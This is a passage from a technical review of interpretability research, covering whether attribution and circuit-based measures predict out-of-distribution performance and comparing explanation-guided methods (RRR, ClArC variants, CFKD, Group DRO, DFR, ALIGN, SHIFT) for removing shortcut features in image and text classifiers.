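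The other two tasks used real X-rays. The first was detecting an enlarged heart in images from the NIH and PadChest, a Spanish collection. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest, and in the test 90% came from the NIH. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, where the two sources differ. The second was detecting pneumonia in X-rays taken from the front or the back. One view supplied 90% of the pneumonia cases in training, and the opposite view supplied most of them in the test. The masks for this task were boxes around the signs of disease.

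The table shows each method's average AUC and the average overlap (IoU) between its input-gradient maps and the masks.

| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff, which makes activations similar with and without the background | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
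| Adversarial, which has the same aim but uses a second network | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask, which penalises gradients outside the mask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons, a similar penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Choosing a method by overlap would have worked reasonably well for the enlarged heart, where it favours ActDiff. For pneumonia it favours GradMask, whose AUC of 0.49 is no better than guessing. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, yet its overlap fell from 0.10 to 0.08, and by at least half with two other kinds of map. When Viviano and colleagues removed the link between view and disease from the training data, standard networks reached an AUC of 0.76 with an overlap of 0.17. GradMask had the same overlap on the original data, so overlap did not distinguish a useful network from a useless one.

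A likely reason is that the shortcut in the crosses task occupied a separate part of the image, while the view of an X-ray affects the whole image. A network can detect the view from pixels inside the box, and no measure of location will reveal this. Unfaithful maps may also have contributed.

None of the networks in the pneumonia experiment produced maps that closely matched the expert's mask, so the result does not cover networks that do. Each map kept as many pixels as the mask contained, so an IoU of 0.17 means less than a third of the highlighted pixels lay inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues also caution that their datasets were small and their shifts unusually severe. Still, a developer who had used overlap to choose a pneumonia model would have chosen badly.

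### Words that people consider important

For text, people can mark the words that justify a label, since there is no background to mask. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained classifiers on short film reviews and tested them on longer film reviews and on reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon. They trained 15 copies with each method, changing only the random seed.

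With standard training, F1 had a standard deviation across copies of 0.6 points on the original kind of review and 4.4 points on the longer film reviews, so a good way to choose among the copies would have been valuable. However, F1 on the new reviews showed no clear correlation with F1 on the original reviews or with the plausibility of the attributions, even when plausibility was measured on the new reviews.

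Some of the training methods also rewarded the classifier when its attributions matched the marked words. One rewarded agreement between the marked words and the attention weights in the network's last layer. The plausibility of those weights rose from 35.6 to 78.6, where 50 is chance, and average F1 on the longer film reviews rose from 91.0 to 93.1. But plausibility barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4, when Ferreira and colleagues measured it with DecompX, an attribution method that covers the whole network. The classifier had apparently changed its last layer without relying much more on the marked words, so the gain in F1 supports the use of plausibility less than it seemed to.

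A stricter method, applied to attention across all layers, did change what the classifiers relied on. Plausibility, measured with a version of DecompX, rose from 57.5 to 81.3, while F1 fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points on each of the four new collections. The study tested only sentiment classification with one type of language model, but it supports the X-ray result in a very different setting.

### Attributions and ten labelled examples

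The developer may be able to label a handful of examples from the new setting. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2022) tests whether attributions on ten such examples can rank models better than accuracy on the same ten. Accuracy is a crude guide with so few examples, since each one changes the score by ten percentage points and ties are common.

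They used two parts of HANS, the challenge set for word-overlap shortcuts, and a similar set called PAWS. PAWS contains pairs such as "I ran from the Grand Canyon to California" and the same sentence with the two places swapped. A model that only compares vocabulary will label them paraphrases. For each set, the researchers designed a measure around the known shortcut, such as the average attribution on the swapped words for PAWS. They also tried general measures, such as the difference between the highest attributions in the two sentences.

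The table shows how often each method picked the better of two models. The models in each comparison had the same architecture but were trained on different amounts of data from the new setting. Random guessing would pick the better model 50% of the time.

| Method | PAWS | HANS, hypothesis repeats a run of words from the premise | HANS, hypothesis repeats a whole clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ten examples | 88.7% | 90.6% | 81.6% |
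| Best measure designed for the shortcut | 91.4% | 91.3% | 87.1% |
| General attribution measures | 56.6% to 74.3% | 50.4% to 69.2% | 50.6% to 75.2% |

Attributions helped when the researchers knew what to look for, but usually only slightly. A second measure designed for PAWS reached only 76.2%, and a developer with ten examples could not have known which of the two measures to trust. Attributions helped most clearly on a synthetic task with two models that were right 95% and 98% of the time. Accuracy on ten examples identified the better model in 58% of samples, while an attribution measure identified it in all of them.

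Comparisons between different architectures were unreliable. On PAWS, a measure based on words shared by the two sentences picked the better model in 0% of samples for one pair of models and 99.6% for another. The measure consistently differed between the models in a pair, but the difference had no fixed relation to performance. Singhal and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a few examples is a surprisingly strong baseline, especially for a developer who doesn't know the shortcut in advance.

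### Predicting which rule a model has learned

The most direct evidence that internal structure can predict behaviour comes from a task in which ordinary tests cannot distinguish the candidates. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Let *o(j)* and *c(j)* be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* symbols of a string of length *n*. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

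$$\text{equal count: } o(n) = c(n)$$

$$\text{nested: } o(n) = c(n)\ \text{ and }\ o(j) \ge c(j)\ \text{for every } j$$

Every training string satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, or neither. The string "())(" satisfies the counting rule because it has two brackets of each kind, but it breaks the nesting rule because its first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On strings like this one, some consistently applied the counting rule, while others mostly applied the nesting rule.

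Li and colleagues looked for a sign of the nesting rule in the models' attention heads, which set how strongly a transformer draws on each earlier symbol. In some heads, the attention weights at the end of the string separated the positions where *c(j)* exceeded *o(j)* from the others. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. They predicted that a model with a hierarchical head would apply the nesting rule to new strings.

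Models with a single layer never learned the nesting rule and never had a hierarchical head. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head applied the nesting rule to most of the new strings. But only 68% of the models that did so had a hierarchical head, so the absence of one was weaker evidence that a model would not apply the rule.

The researchers then compared this prediction with two alternatives on models they had set aside. One combined general statistics of the attention weights, such as how concentrated they were. The other used only the training settings, including the number of layers and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The figures are AUCs for identifying models that follow the nesting rule.

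| Predictor | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A developer who had already trained many similar models would have best predicted performance on new data from the settings alone. The attention patterns helped when the combination of layers and weight decay was new, because past results for other settings were then almost useless.

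A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model might move the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't", or the main clause's auxiliary, "does". In familiar sentences, the first auxiliary was always the main clause's. Li and colleagues found a head that concentrated on the main clause's auxiliary in 59 of the models. Their figures imply that about 45 of these 59 followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. Since around two thirds of all the models followed the rule, a developer could have guessed that any given model would, and finding the head improved on that guess only moderately.

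### Predicting whether an answer is right

Training hundreds of large language models is impractical. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) mainly studied one existing model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict which of its answers were correct.

In one task, the prompt asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts. A sound method compares the price with each limit and combines the results. Huang and colleagues first located the part of the model's activations that represents an intermediate result of this kind. Their main technique, counterfactual simulation, then checks whether the model's answer to a new prompt comes from the same mechanism:

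1. Run the model on the new prompt *x*, and record its answer *M(x)* and the value *V(x)* of the located part.
2. Run the model on a prompt *bᵢ* that it is known to answer correctly, but replace the located part with *V(x)*.
3. Check whether the answer is now the same as *M(x)*.
4. Repeat with *k* such prompts and compute the share of matches.

In the simplest case, the score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[M_{V \leftarrow V(x)}(b_i) = M(x)\big]$$

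A high score means the transplanted value alone is enough to reproduce the answer, while a low score suggests that the answer depended on something else in the prompt, such as an unfamiliar format.

The price task shows how performance on familiar prompts can mislead a developer choosing a predictor. On those prompts, a simple classifier trained on activations at the end of the prompt predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. When the researchers changed the currency format, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation's fell to 0.856. The model's own confidence had an AUC of 0.631 or less.

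Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten kinds of change tested across five tasks, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller where researchers knew only part of the mechanism. This was the case for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, because law and algebra questions share little besides their format.

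These results concern single answers from one model. A developer might rank models by averaging such scores over many new prompts, but Huang and colleagues did not test this. Someone also has to work out how the model solves the task before the method can be used, which is a large requirement for most practical uses.

### Whether a measure has to be causal

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably indicate whether those answers are right. Their evidence supports part of this claim. A simple classifier trained on the located part of the activations also scored 0.955 on familiar price questions, but it fell to 0.693 after the currency change, not far above the classifier that used the end of the prompt. Much of the advantage therefore came from testing what the located part did, not just from locating it. Some features in early layers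 strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether its final answer is right or wrong.

Li and colleagues take the opposing view that a measure can predict behaviour without causing it. They tested this by ablating the attention heads, forcing them to weight all earlier symbols equally. If hierarchical heads carried out the nesting rule, ablation should have made models follow it less often. This happened in models where, on the new strings, a head consistently attended more to positions with too many closing brackets. In another group, the heads attended to the remaining positions when the whole string was balanced. Ablation made these models follow the rule more often, even though the presence of such heads was also associated with following it.

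The bracket task is weaker evidence than this reversal suggests, because Li and colleagues grouped the heads in that comparison by their behaviour on new strings, whereas the prediction used only familiar ones. When they grouped the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both groups. The question task gives clearer support, since ablating the relevant heads changed the models' choice of rule by less than one percentage point on average, yet the presence of those heads still predicted the rule with an AUC of 0.76.

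So a measure does not have to be causal to be predictive, at least when it compares models from similar training runs. Learning the nesting rule may tend to produce certain attention patterns as a side effect, and these patterns can still identify the models that learned it. The measure works on a new model only if the same side effect appears there. The drop from 0.85 to 0.73 with unfamiliar settings suggests that the link between the rule and the patterns weakens as models become less alike.

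Huang and colleagues gave their predictors a harder test by changing the prompts themselves. A feature that accompanies correct answers to familiar prompts may stop doing so when the prompts change, much as a hospital tag stops predicting illness at another hospital. A causal measure is safer when the inputs change because its tie to the mechanism gives some protection against this failure. A correlated measure can still be adequate for comparing closely related models.

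### Comparing circuits across domains

Both of these methods require a researcher to know which rule or mechanism to look for, but the Circuit Alignment Score doesn't. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, September 2026) presents the score as a way to rank image classifiers without data from the setting where developers will use them.

A circuit here is the small set of units and connections that produces a network's predictions for one class. The method extracts a circuit for each class from each domain, such as photographs or sketches. A graph kernel κ, which compares the units and connections in two circuits, then gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. Let *Sᵢⱼ* be the similarity between the circuit for class *i* in one domain and the circuit for class *j* in another. With *c* classes, the score is

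$$\text{CAS} = \frac{S_{11} + S_{22} + \dots + S_{cc}}{c} - \frac{\text{sum of every } S_{ij} \text{ with } i \text{ different from } j}{c^2 - c}$$

The first term is the average similarity between circuits for the same class, and the second is the average for different classes. Suppose a network's circuits for "dog" in photographs and sketches have a similarity of 0.8, its circuits for "guitar" have 0.7, and the two pairs that mix dog and guitar have 0.2 and 0.3. The score is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. It would fall if the network used less similar circuits to recognise dogs in photographs and sketches, or if its circuits for dogs and guitars became more alike.

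Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on 48 classifiers, one for each combination of four architectures, four training methods and three forms of regularisation. The images came from PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. They trained each classifier on three of these four image styles, averaged its score over pairs of those three, and measured its accuracy on the fourth. The average rank correlation between score and accuracy was 0.88, where 1 would mean that the score ranked the classifiers in exactly the same order as their accuracy. CKA, the best rival similarity measure, which compares activations instead of circuits, reached 0.58.

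As Banerjee and colleagues claim, the score needs no data from the new domain, but it does need images with class labels from several training domains. The method trains small additional networks, called adapters, on those images before extracting the circuits, so their description of it as using a model's weights alone is misleading. With only one training domain, the correlation fell to between about 0.39 and 0.52, because there was no second domain to compare. A hospital with X-rays from a single source would therefore get much less from the method.

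Ordinary accuracy on held-back images from the training domains is a more demanding comparison than CKA. Its rank correlation was 0.73, which is 0.15 below the circuit score's. On two larger collections, Office-Home and DomainNet, the circuit score reached 0.82 and 0.79, against 0.68 and 0.62 for ordinary accuracy. When cartoons were the new domain, a developer would have had to try the top five models by circuit score to include the best one, or the top seven by ordinary accuracy. A related circuit method did better on PACS, at 0.98, but it requires data from outside the training domains.

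Banerjee and colleagues prove that rankings by the score become more stable as the number of domains grows. But concluding that a stable ranking is also correct requires assuming that a model with higher accuracy on new domains always has a higher score. They prove a link between circuits and accuracy only for the limiting case of a model that is perfectly accurate on every domain. For ordinary models, only the observed correlation between score and accuracy supports the assumption. Correctly predicting the ranking of new models, trained by methods the researchers had not used before, would raise confidence the most.

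In the bracket experiment, training settings predicted the rule better than attention did when the settings were familiar. Architecture and training method might likewise predict the accuracy of the 48 image classifiers, which differ greatly in both, but the comparison with other predictors does not include one based on these settings alone. Classifiers trained by one method clustered at low scores and low accuracy, and those trained by another at high scores and high accuracy. The circuit score also ranked classifiers well within a single architecture, so differences in architecture cannot fully explain its success, but differences in training method could still explain much of that ranking.

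### What separates the successes from the failures

The measures that failed mostly compared the parts of the input a model used with the parts a person thought it should use. This works when the intended solution and the shortcut are in different places, as in the pictures of crosses. It helps little when a shortcut spreads through the whole image, or when two models use the same words in different ways. The more successful measures tracked a difference in how the models processed their inputs. Li and colleagues knew that the two bracket rules differ on particular positions, and Huang and colleagues knew which intermediate results a sound answer requires. Banerjee and colleagues did not know the relevant difference in advance, but they had several domains in which it could appear.

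A raw score is hard to interpret until someone has compared it with performance, and the comparison may not hold for another architecture. A developer who wants to choose models by such a score should first check it on similar earlier models whose performance on new data is known. The score should also predict performance better than the alternatives that are easier to obtain, which are accuracy on the available data, the training settings, and accuracy on a few labelled examples from the new setting. In several of these studies, at least one of those alternatives predicted performance nearly as well as the interpretability measure, or better.

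Whether interpretability scores predict the performance of the strongest reasoning models on new data is still unknown. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to test this on olympiad mathematics. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model would still succeed on altered versions, such as the same triangle with different side lengths. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In early trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier that used the model's activations was right 58.4% of the time, and one that used signals of the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69.2% of the time.

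## Whether correcting explanations improves the model

A developer who finds that a model relies on a hospital tag can collect untagged X-rays of sick patients, or erase the tags and retrain. New patients are expensive to find, and erasing works only if the cue can be cut out of the image. A third option is to use the explanation as a training signal. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, argue that if an explanation faithfully describes a model's behaviour, then forcing the explanation to agree with expert knowledge should change the behaviour too.

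Correcting a model's explanations has the advantage of adding information that the labels lack. If every sick patient's scan has a tag on it and no healthy patient's does, a rule based on tags fits the labels as well as a rule based on lungs. A radiologist can mark the tags as irrelevant, which favors the rule based on lungs.

Ross and colleagues trained a network to sort images of 25 coloured pixels into two classes. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule alone gave perfect accuracy, but the network learned the corner rule every time they trained it. When they penalised reliance on the corners, it learned the other rule. Marking the corners in as few as 50 images was enough, provided every training step included some of those images.

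### Penalising the wrong pixels

The method adds one term to the usual training objective:

$$L = \text{prediction error} + \lambda_1\sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^2 + \lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \sum_k \frac{\partial \log \hat{y}_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification error, and the last discourages large weights θ. In the middle term, *A* is 1 for every pixel *d* of image *n* that an expert has marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The quantity *g* is an input gradient, summed over the classes *k*, so the term grows when a small change to a marked pixel would change the output. If that gradient is 0.1 for one marked pixel and λ₁ is 1,000, the pixel adds 1,000 × 0.1² = 10 to the loss. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant pixels because nobody knows how large the gradients on relevant pixels should be.

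One test of the penalty used handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the patch revealed the digit, and in the test images it was random. A network trained without the penalty scored 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images, while the same kind of network scored 96% on digits without patches. Penalising gradients on the patches raised the test score to roughly 96%.

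When no expert has marked anything, the developer can train one network, mark the pixels with its largest gradients, and train another that has to avoid them. Repeating this produces a collection of networks for an expert to choose from. On the digits, the second network already recovered the lost accuracy, although some later ones went back to using the patches.

The strength λ₁ is hard to choose, because a model that keeps the shortcut scores better on a validation set that also contains it. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. The penalty also requires the shortcut to be in a specific part of the input. In Viviano and colleagues' X-ray experiments, the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray, which has no specific location, and the penalty left pneumonia detection almost as bad as before.

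### Removing a direction inside the network

A change in brightness affects every pixel, but it may correspond to a single direction in a network's activations. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that use such directions. To find one, the developer labels some images by whether they have the cue, which takes less work than outlining pixels, and computes a concept activation vector from them.

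The usual way to get this vector, training a linear classifier, can give the wrong direction. Suppose a tag raises the activity of neuron 1 by one unit, and both neuron 1 and neuron 2 vary with the exposure of the X-ray. The best classifier subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1 to cancel the exposure, so its direction is (1, −1), although the tag affects only neuron 1. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, recommend a direction based on covariance:

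$$h = \sum_{x,t}\big(a(x)-\bar{a}\big)\big(t-\bar{t}\big)$$

Here *a(x)* is the activation vector and *t* is 1 for images with the cue and 0 for the rest. Neuron 2 drops out of the sum because its activity is unrelated to the tag. In tests with planted cues on one network, this direction had a similarity of over 0.9 (1 is a perfect match) with the average change the cue caused, while directions from linear classifiers scored below 0.6.

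The three main versions use the direction differently:

- **Projective ClArC (P-ClArC)** sets every image's activation along the direction to the average for clean images. If a tagged image has a value of 5 and clean images average 1, the method subtracts 4. Further training is optional.
- **Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC)** does the reverse, giving every image the average value for images with the cue. It then trains the later layers, which can no longer use the cue to separate the classes.
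- **Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC)** leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty for sensitivity to the direction:

$$L_{RR} = \big(\nabla_a f(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2$$

The penalty can apply only to chosen classes. This matters when, for example, a timestamp is a shortcut for recognising a fish but a reasonable clue to a digital clock. The first two versions suppress the timestamp for both classes.

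Dreyer and colleagues, who developed RR-ClArC, compared all of these with the pixel penalty. The table gives the accuracy of one network, VGG-16, on test images that contain the misleading cue.

| Method | Brightness (age from hand X-rays) | Faint digital pattern (skin lesions) | Timestamp (ImageNet) | Collar (hair colour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 49.8% | 34.9% | 43.5% | 82.8% |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 49.8% | 42.8% | 49.6% | 91.2% |
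| P-ClArC | 77.4% | 49.0% | 62.6% | 60.8% |
| A-ClArC | 69.0% | 49.5% | 60.9% | 90.4% |
| RR-ClArC | 77.7% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 92.6% |

The pixel penalty did not help with brightness because the "irrelevant" region was the whole image. RR-ClArC scored highest or tied for highest on these images for all three network types tested, but it sometimes reduced accuracy on clean images, by up to 5.5 percentage points. Projection was riskier, cutting VGG-16's accuracy on clean images in the hair-colour task from 93.7% to 56.6%, probably because the direction for collars also carried information needed for the task.

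The researchers also report that RR-ClArC brought TCAV scores closer to 0.5, the value for a cue with no consistent effect. Accuracy is better evidence than these scores because the training penalty and the TCAV score use the same direction, and a measure can become uninformative once training optimises it.

### Adding the missing examples

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) changes the training data. In the hospital case, it would work like this:

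1. An image generator makes a small, realistic edit to a tagged sick patient's X-ray that changes the model's answer from "sick" to "healthy". If the model relies on the tag, the edit may simply remove it.
2. A teacher, normally a human expert, looks at the edited image. The lungs are still diseased, so the teacher labels it "sick".
3. The image joins the training data as an untagged sick patient, which is exactly the kind of example the data lacked.
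4. The model trains on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle can repeat.

If the edit had made the lungs look healthy, the teacher would have agreed with the model, and the method would have discarded the image. The share of edits on which teacher and model agree also measures progress. In principle, the method works even when the original data contain no untagged sick patients.

Two well-known alternatives use no explanations, only group labels that record each image's class and whether it has the cue. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), from Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 work, trains for the worst group instead of the average:

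$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \text{average loss on group } g$$

In practice it updates the model on every group but gives more weight to groups with higher losses. It also needs strong regularisation, because a large network can memorise a small group and still rely on the shortcut for new images.

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) assumes that a biased network has already learned the right features but gives them too little weight. It keeps the features and retrains only the final layer, on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group.

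### A comparison with very few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC, RR-ClArC, CFKD and these two baselines under conditions that a hospital might face. They used five image collections, each with two classes:

- **Squares:** computer-drawn images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- **Smiling:** celebrity photographs with a watermark that is usually bolder on smiling faces.
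- **Blond:** celebrity photographs in which gender is the shortcut for hair colour.
- **Tissue:** microscope images from Camelyon17, a breast cancer dataset, in which each hospital's typical colouring is the shortcut for cancer.
- **Follicles:** 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which size is a naturally occurring shortcut for maturity.

For the first four, the researchers made two versions of 1,000 images each, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the version with two rare groups, the shortcut matched the correct class in 98% of images. In the version with one rare group, only one class had this imbalance, and the shortcut was evenly split in the other. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images.

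The uncorrected networks did well on ordinary validation. On Squares with two rare groups, the network reached 97.5% validation accuracy, but on a balanced test set it classified only 1.8% of its worst group correctly. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test images when the methods that need group labels were given the true labels.

| Data | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
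|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 37.3% | 50.3% | 4.8% |
| Squares, one rare group | 12.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 34.1% |
| Smiling, one rare group | 1.0% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 42.7% | 1.5% |
| Blond, two rare groups | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
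| Blond, one rare group | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 55.8% | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| Tissue, two rare groups | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Tissue, one rare group | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

Explanation-based methods generally did better, and CFKD was the most consistent, with the highest average accuracy across the four groups on six of the nine datasets. Averaged over the nine datasets, worst-group accuracy rose from 22% before correction to 63% with CFKD, 61% with RR-ClArC, 48% with both P-ClArC and Group DRO, and 36% with DFR. On this measure, only two of the three explanation-based methods, CFKD and RR-ClArC, outperformed Group DRO.

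CFKD also had the worst single failure, lowering worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2% on the tissue data with one rare group. Delzer and Bender looked at the edited images but could not tell why, because judging whether an artificial image shows cancer requires a pathologist.

Several features of the design favoured CFKD. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD, unlike its rivals, had indirect access to knowledge of the rare groups. The researchers used this network in place of a human expert, who would make mistakes and would have to review up to 4,000 edited images for each dataset of 1,000. The test is also not independent, because Bender is a co-author of CFKD and Delzer worked on a later paper about it.

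The baselines were tested under unfavorable conditions. DFR's developers advise retraining on data the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender had no spare images and reused 32 from the training set. Most of the networks already classified those 32 almost perfectly, which left almost nothing to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network still made mistakes on them, DFR achieved the best worst-group accuracy of any method. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it was used to correct one that had already learned the shortcut.

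These choices suited the researchers' question of how to fix an existing model with the available data. A team with several hundred counterexamples has less reason to expect the same ranking.

### Tuning on two images

Most of these methods have settings, such as which layer to correct and how strongly to penalize. Delzer and Bender chose them by average accuracy across the four validation groups, except for CFKD, where they used its teacher's agreement. When a group has two images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one changed prediction moves the four-group average by 12.5 points.

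Suppose a bad model has a 20% chance of getting each of two rare images right. It will get both right 4% of the time, so a search over 100 bad settings would produce about four that look perfect. A good model with a 90% chance on each image would miss at least one 19% of the time. A long search is therefore likely to find a bad model that looks perfect by chance. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC needed long searches, while Group DRO and DFR had fewer settings to try and so fewer chances of picking such a model.

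For P-ClArC on the Blond data with one rare group, correcting right after the first layer did best in validation, but correcting at a middle layer would have worked better on the test images. RR-ClArC was especially sensitive to its settings. Small changes could alter the results drastically, and settings that worked well on one dataset often failed on another.

CFKD partly avoids the problem because it does not use group labels to choose its settings. With the other methods, a developer might get better results by moving some rare images from training to validation, or by collecting a few dozen more before tuning. Delzer and Bender did not test either remedy.

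### Finding the groups automatically

A developer who has just discovered a shortcut seldom has true group labels showing which images contain it. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiment with groups from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), the method that had sorted horse pictures by their source tag.

SpRAy worked almost perfectly on Squares and poorly elsewhere. It produced no usable groups for either version of Blond, for Smiling with one rare group, or for the tissue data with two rare groups. On the other version of Smiling, it put 30 images in the group of unsmiling faces with bold watermarks, but only 20% of them belonged there. Sometimes it found a different pattern, grouping some tissue images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and celebrities by background colour.

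Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on plots of the maps. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and a developer who didn't would probably do worse. The horse tag had been easier to find because it was either present or absent and appeared on about a fifth of the pictures. These rare groups had ten images each, and some of the cues varied continuously.

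The next table shows how worst-group accuracy changed when SpRAy's labels replaced the true ones.

| Data | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 4.8% → 5.0% | 50.3% → 49.0% | 37.3% → 39.7% | 53.6% → 75.2% |
| Squares, one rare group | 50.0% → 45.2% | 58.8% → 56.0% | 63.0% → 32.2% | 81.0% → 73.8% |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 34.1% → 18.8% | 4.8% → 40.8% | 27.6% → 34.6% | 32.6% → 12.6% |
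| Tissue, one rare group | 60.5% → 57.5% | 75.6% → 38.6% | 65.3% → 32.2% | 54.9% → 34.7% |
| Follicles | 70.8% → 66.7% | 66.7% → 59.3% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 66.7% → 45.8% |

Most figures fell, as expected. But although SpRAy's labels for Squares were nearly identical to the true ones, RR-ClArC gained 22 points on one version and P-ClArC lost 31 on the other. Group DRO gained 36 points on Smiling, even though the labels were clearly worse. Such large swings from these label changes mean that chance has a large influence on any single result, and that the ranking of methods is less certain than it appears in the tables.

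Better ways of finding groups, such as UNMASK for text, would help methods of both kinds.

### Learning what to look at

Some methods dispense with human marks altogether. A favourable result comes from Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, who developed a method called ALIGN. It trains a second network, the masker, alongside the classifier. Let *M(x)* be the masker's highlighted region and *f* the classifier's probability for the correct class. The main part of the masker's loss is

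$$\Big(\big[f(x\odot M(x)) - f(x\odot(1-M(x)))\big] - 1\Big)^2$$

where ⊙ keeps only the chosen part of the image. The loss is lowest when the highlighted region alone makes the classifier certain and the rest of the image gives it nothing to go on. Other terms keep the region small and smooth. The classifier then trains to be accurate and to produce Grad-CAM maps that match the region.

Hong and colleagues compared ALIGN with ordinary training and five other methods: IRM, Mixup, SGT, SGDrop and DRE. The last three also use saliency or explanations in training. They trained models on each of the four photograph collections in the VLCS benchmark and tested them on the other three, which gives 12 pairings. For these pairings, they report results only for ALIGN, ordinary training, SGT, SGDrop and DRE. ALIGN was the most accurate in eight pairings, and its widest lead was 96.6% against 91.9%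 for the runner-up. In the other four it did worse than ordinary training, by as much as 7.6 points. ALIGN averaged 65.9% across all 12 and ordinary training 64.6%, a modest gain given that ALIGN requires training a second network.

Mask quality matters. When the researchers replaced the learned masks with outlines from Segment Anything, a general tool for separating objects in images, accuracy within each VLCS collection was lower than with no mask guidance.

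Results for DRE show how much such gains depend on the setting. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) developed DRE in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* to keep a model's explanations consistent across several sources of training data. They report that it raised accuracy on unfamiliar sources from 77.5% to 79.5% on VLCS, and from 46.1% to 53.0% on wildlife photographs from camera traps. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, which had only one training source at a time, its average accuracy was slightly lower than that of ordinary training.

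ALIGN also lacks the expert input that made the original idea attractive. If a classifier can recognise sick patients by their tags, a masker that highlights the tag will achieve a low loss. ALIGN's results support the claim that guiding attention can improve generalisation, but they offer little assurance that the method would stop a model from relying on a strong shortcut.

### Editing the features of a language model

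For text, a person can supply the missing knowledge by judging a model's internal features instead of pixels. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested this method, which they call SHIFT, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels could not help separate profession from gender.

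SHIFT has four steps:

1. **Find the features that matter.** Sparse autoencoders split the model's activations into features. The researchers estimate how much the classifier's error *m* would change if they set a feature's activation *a* to zero. The simplest estimate is

$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(0 - a)$$

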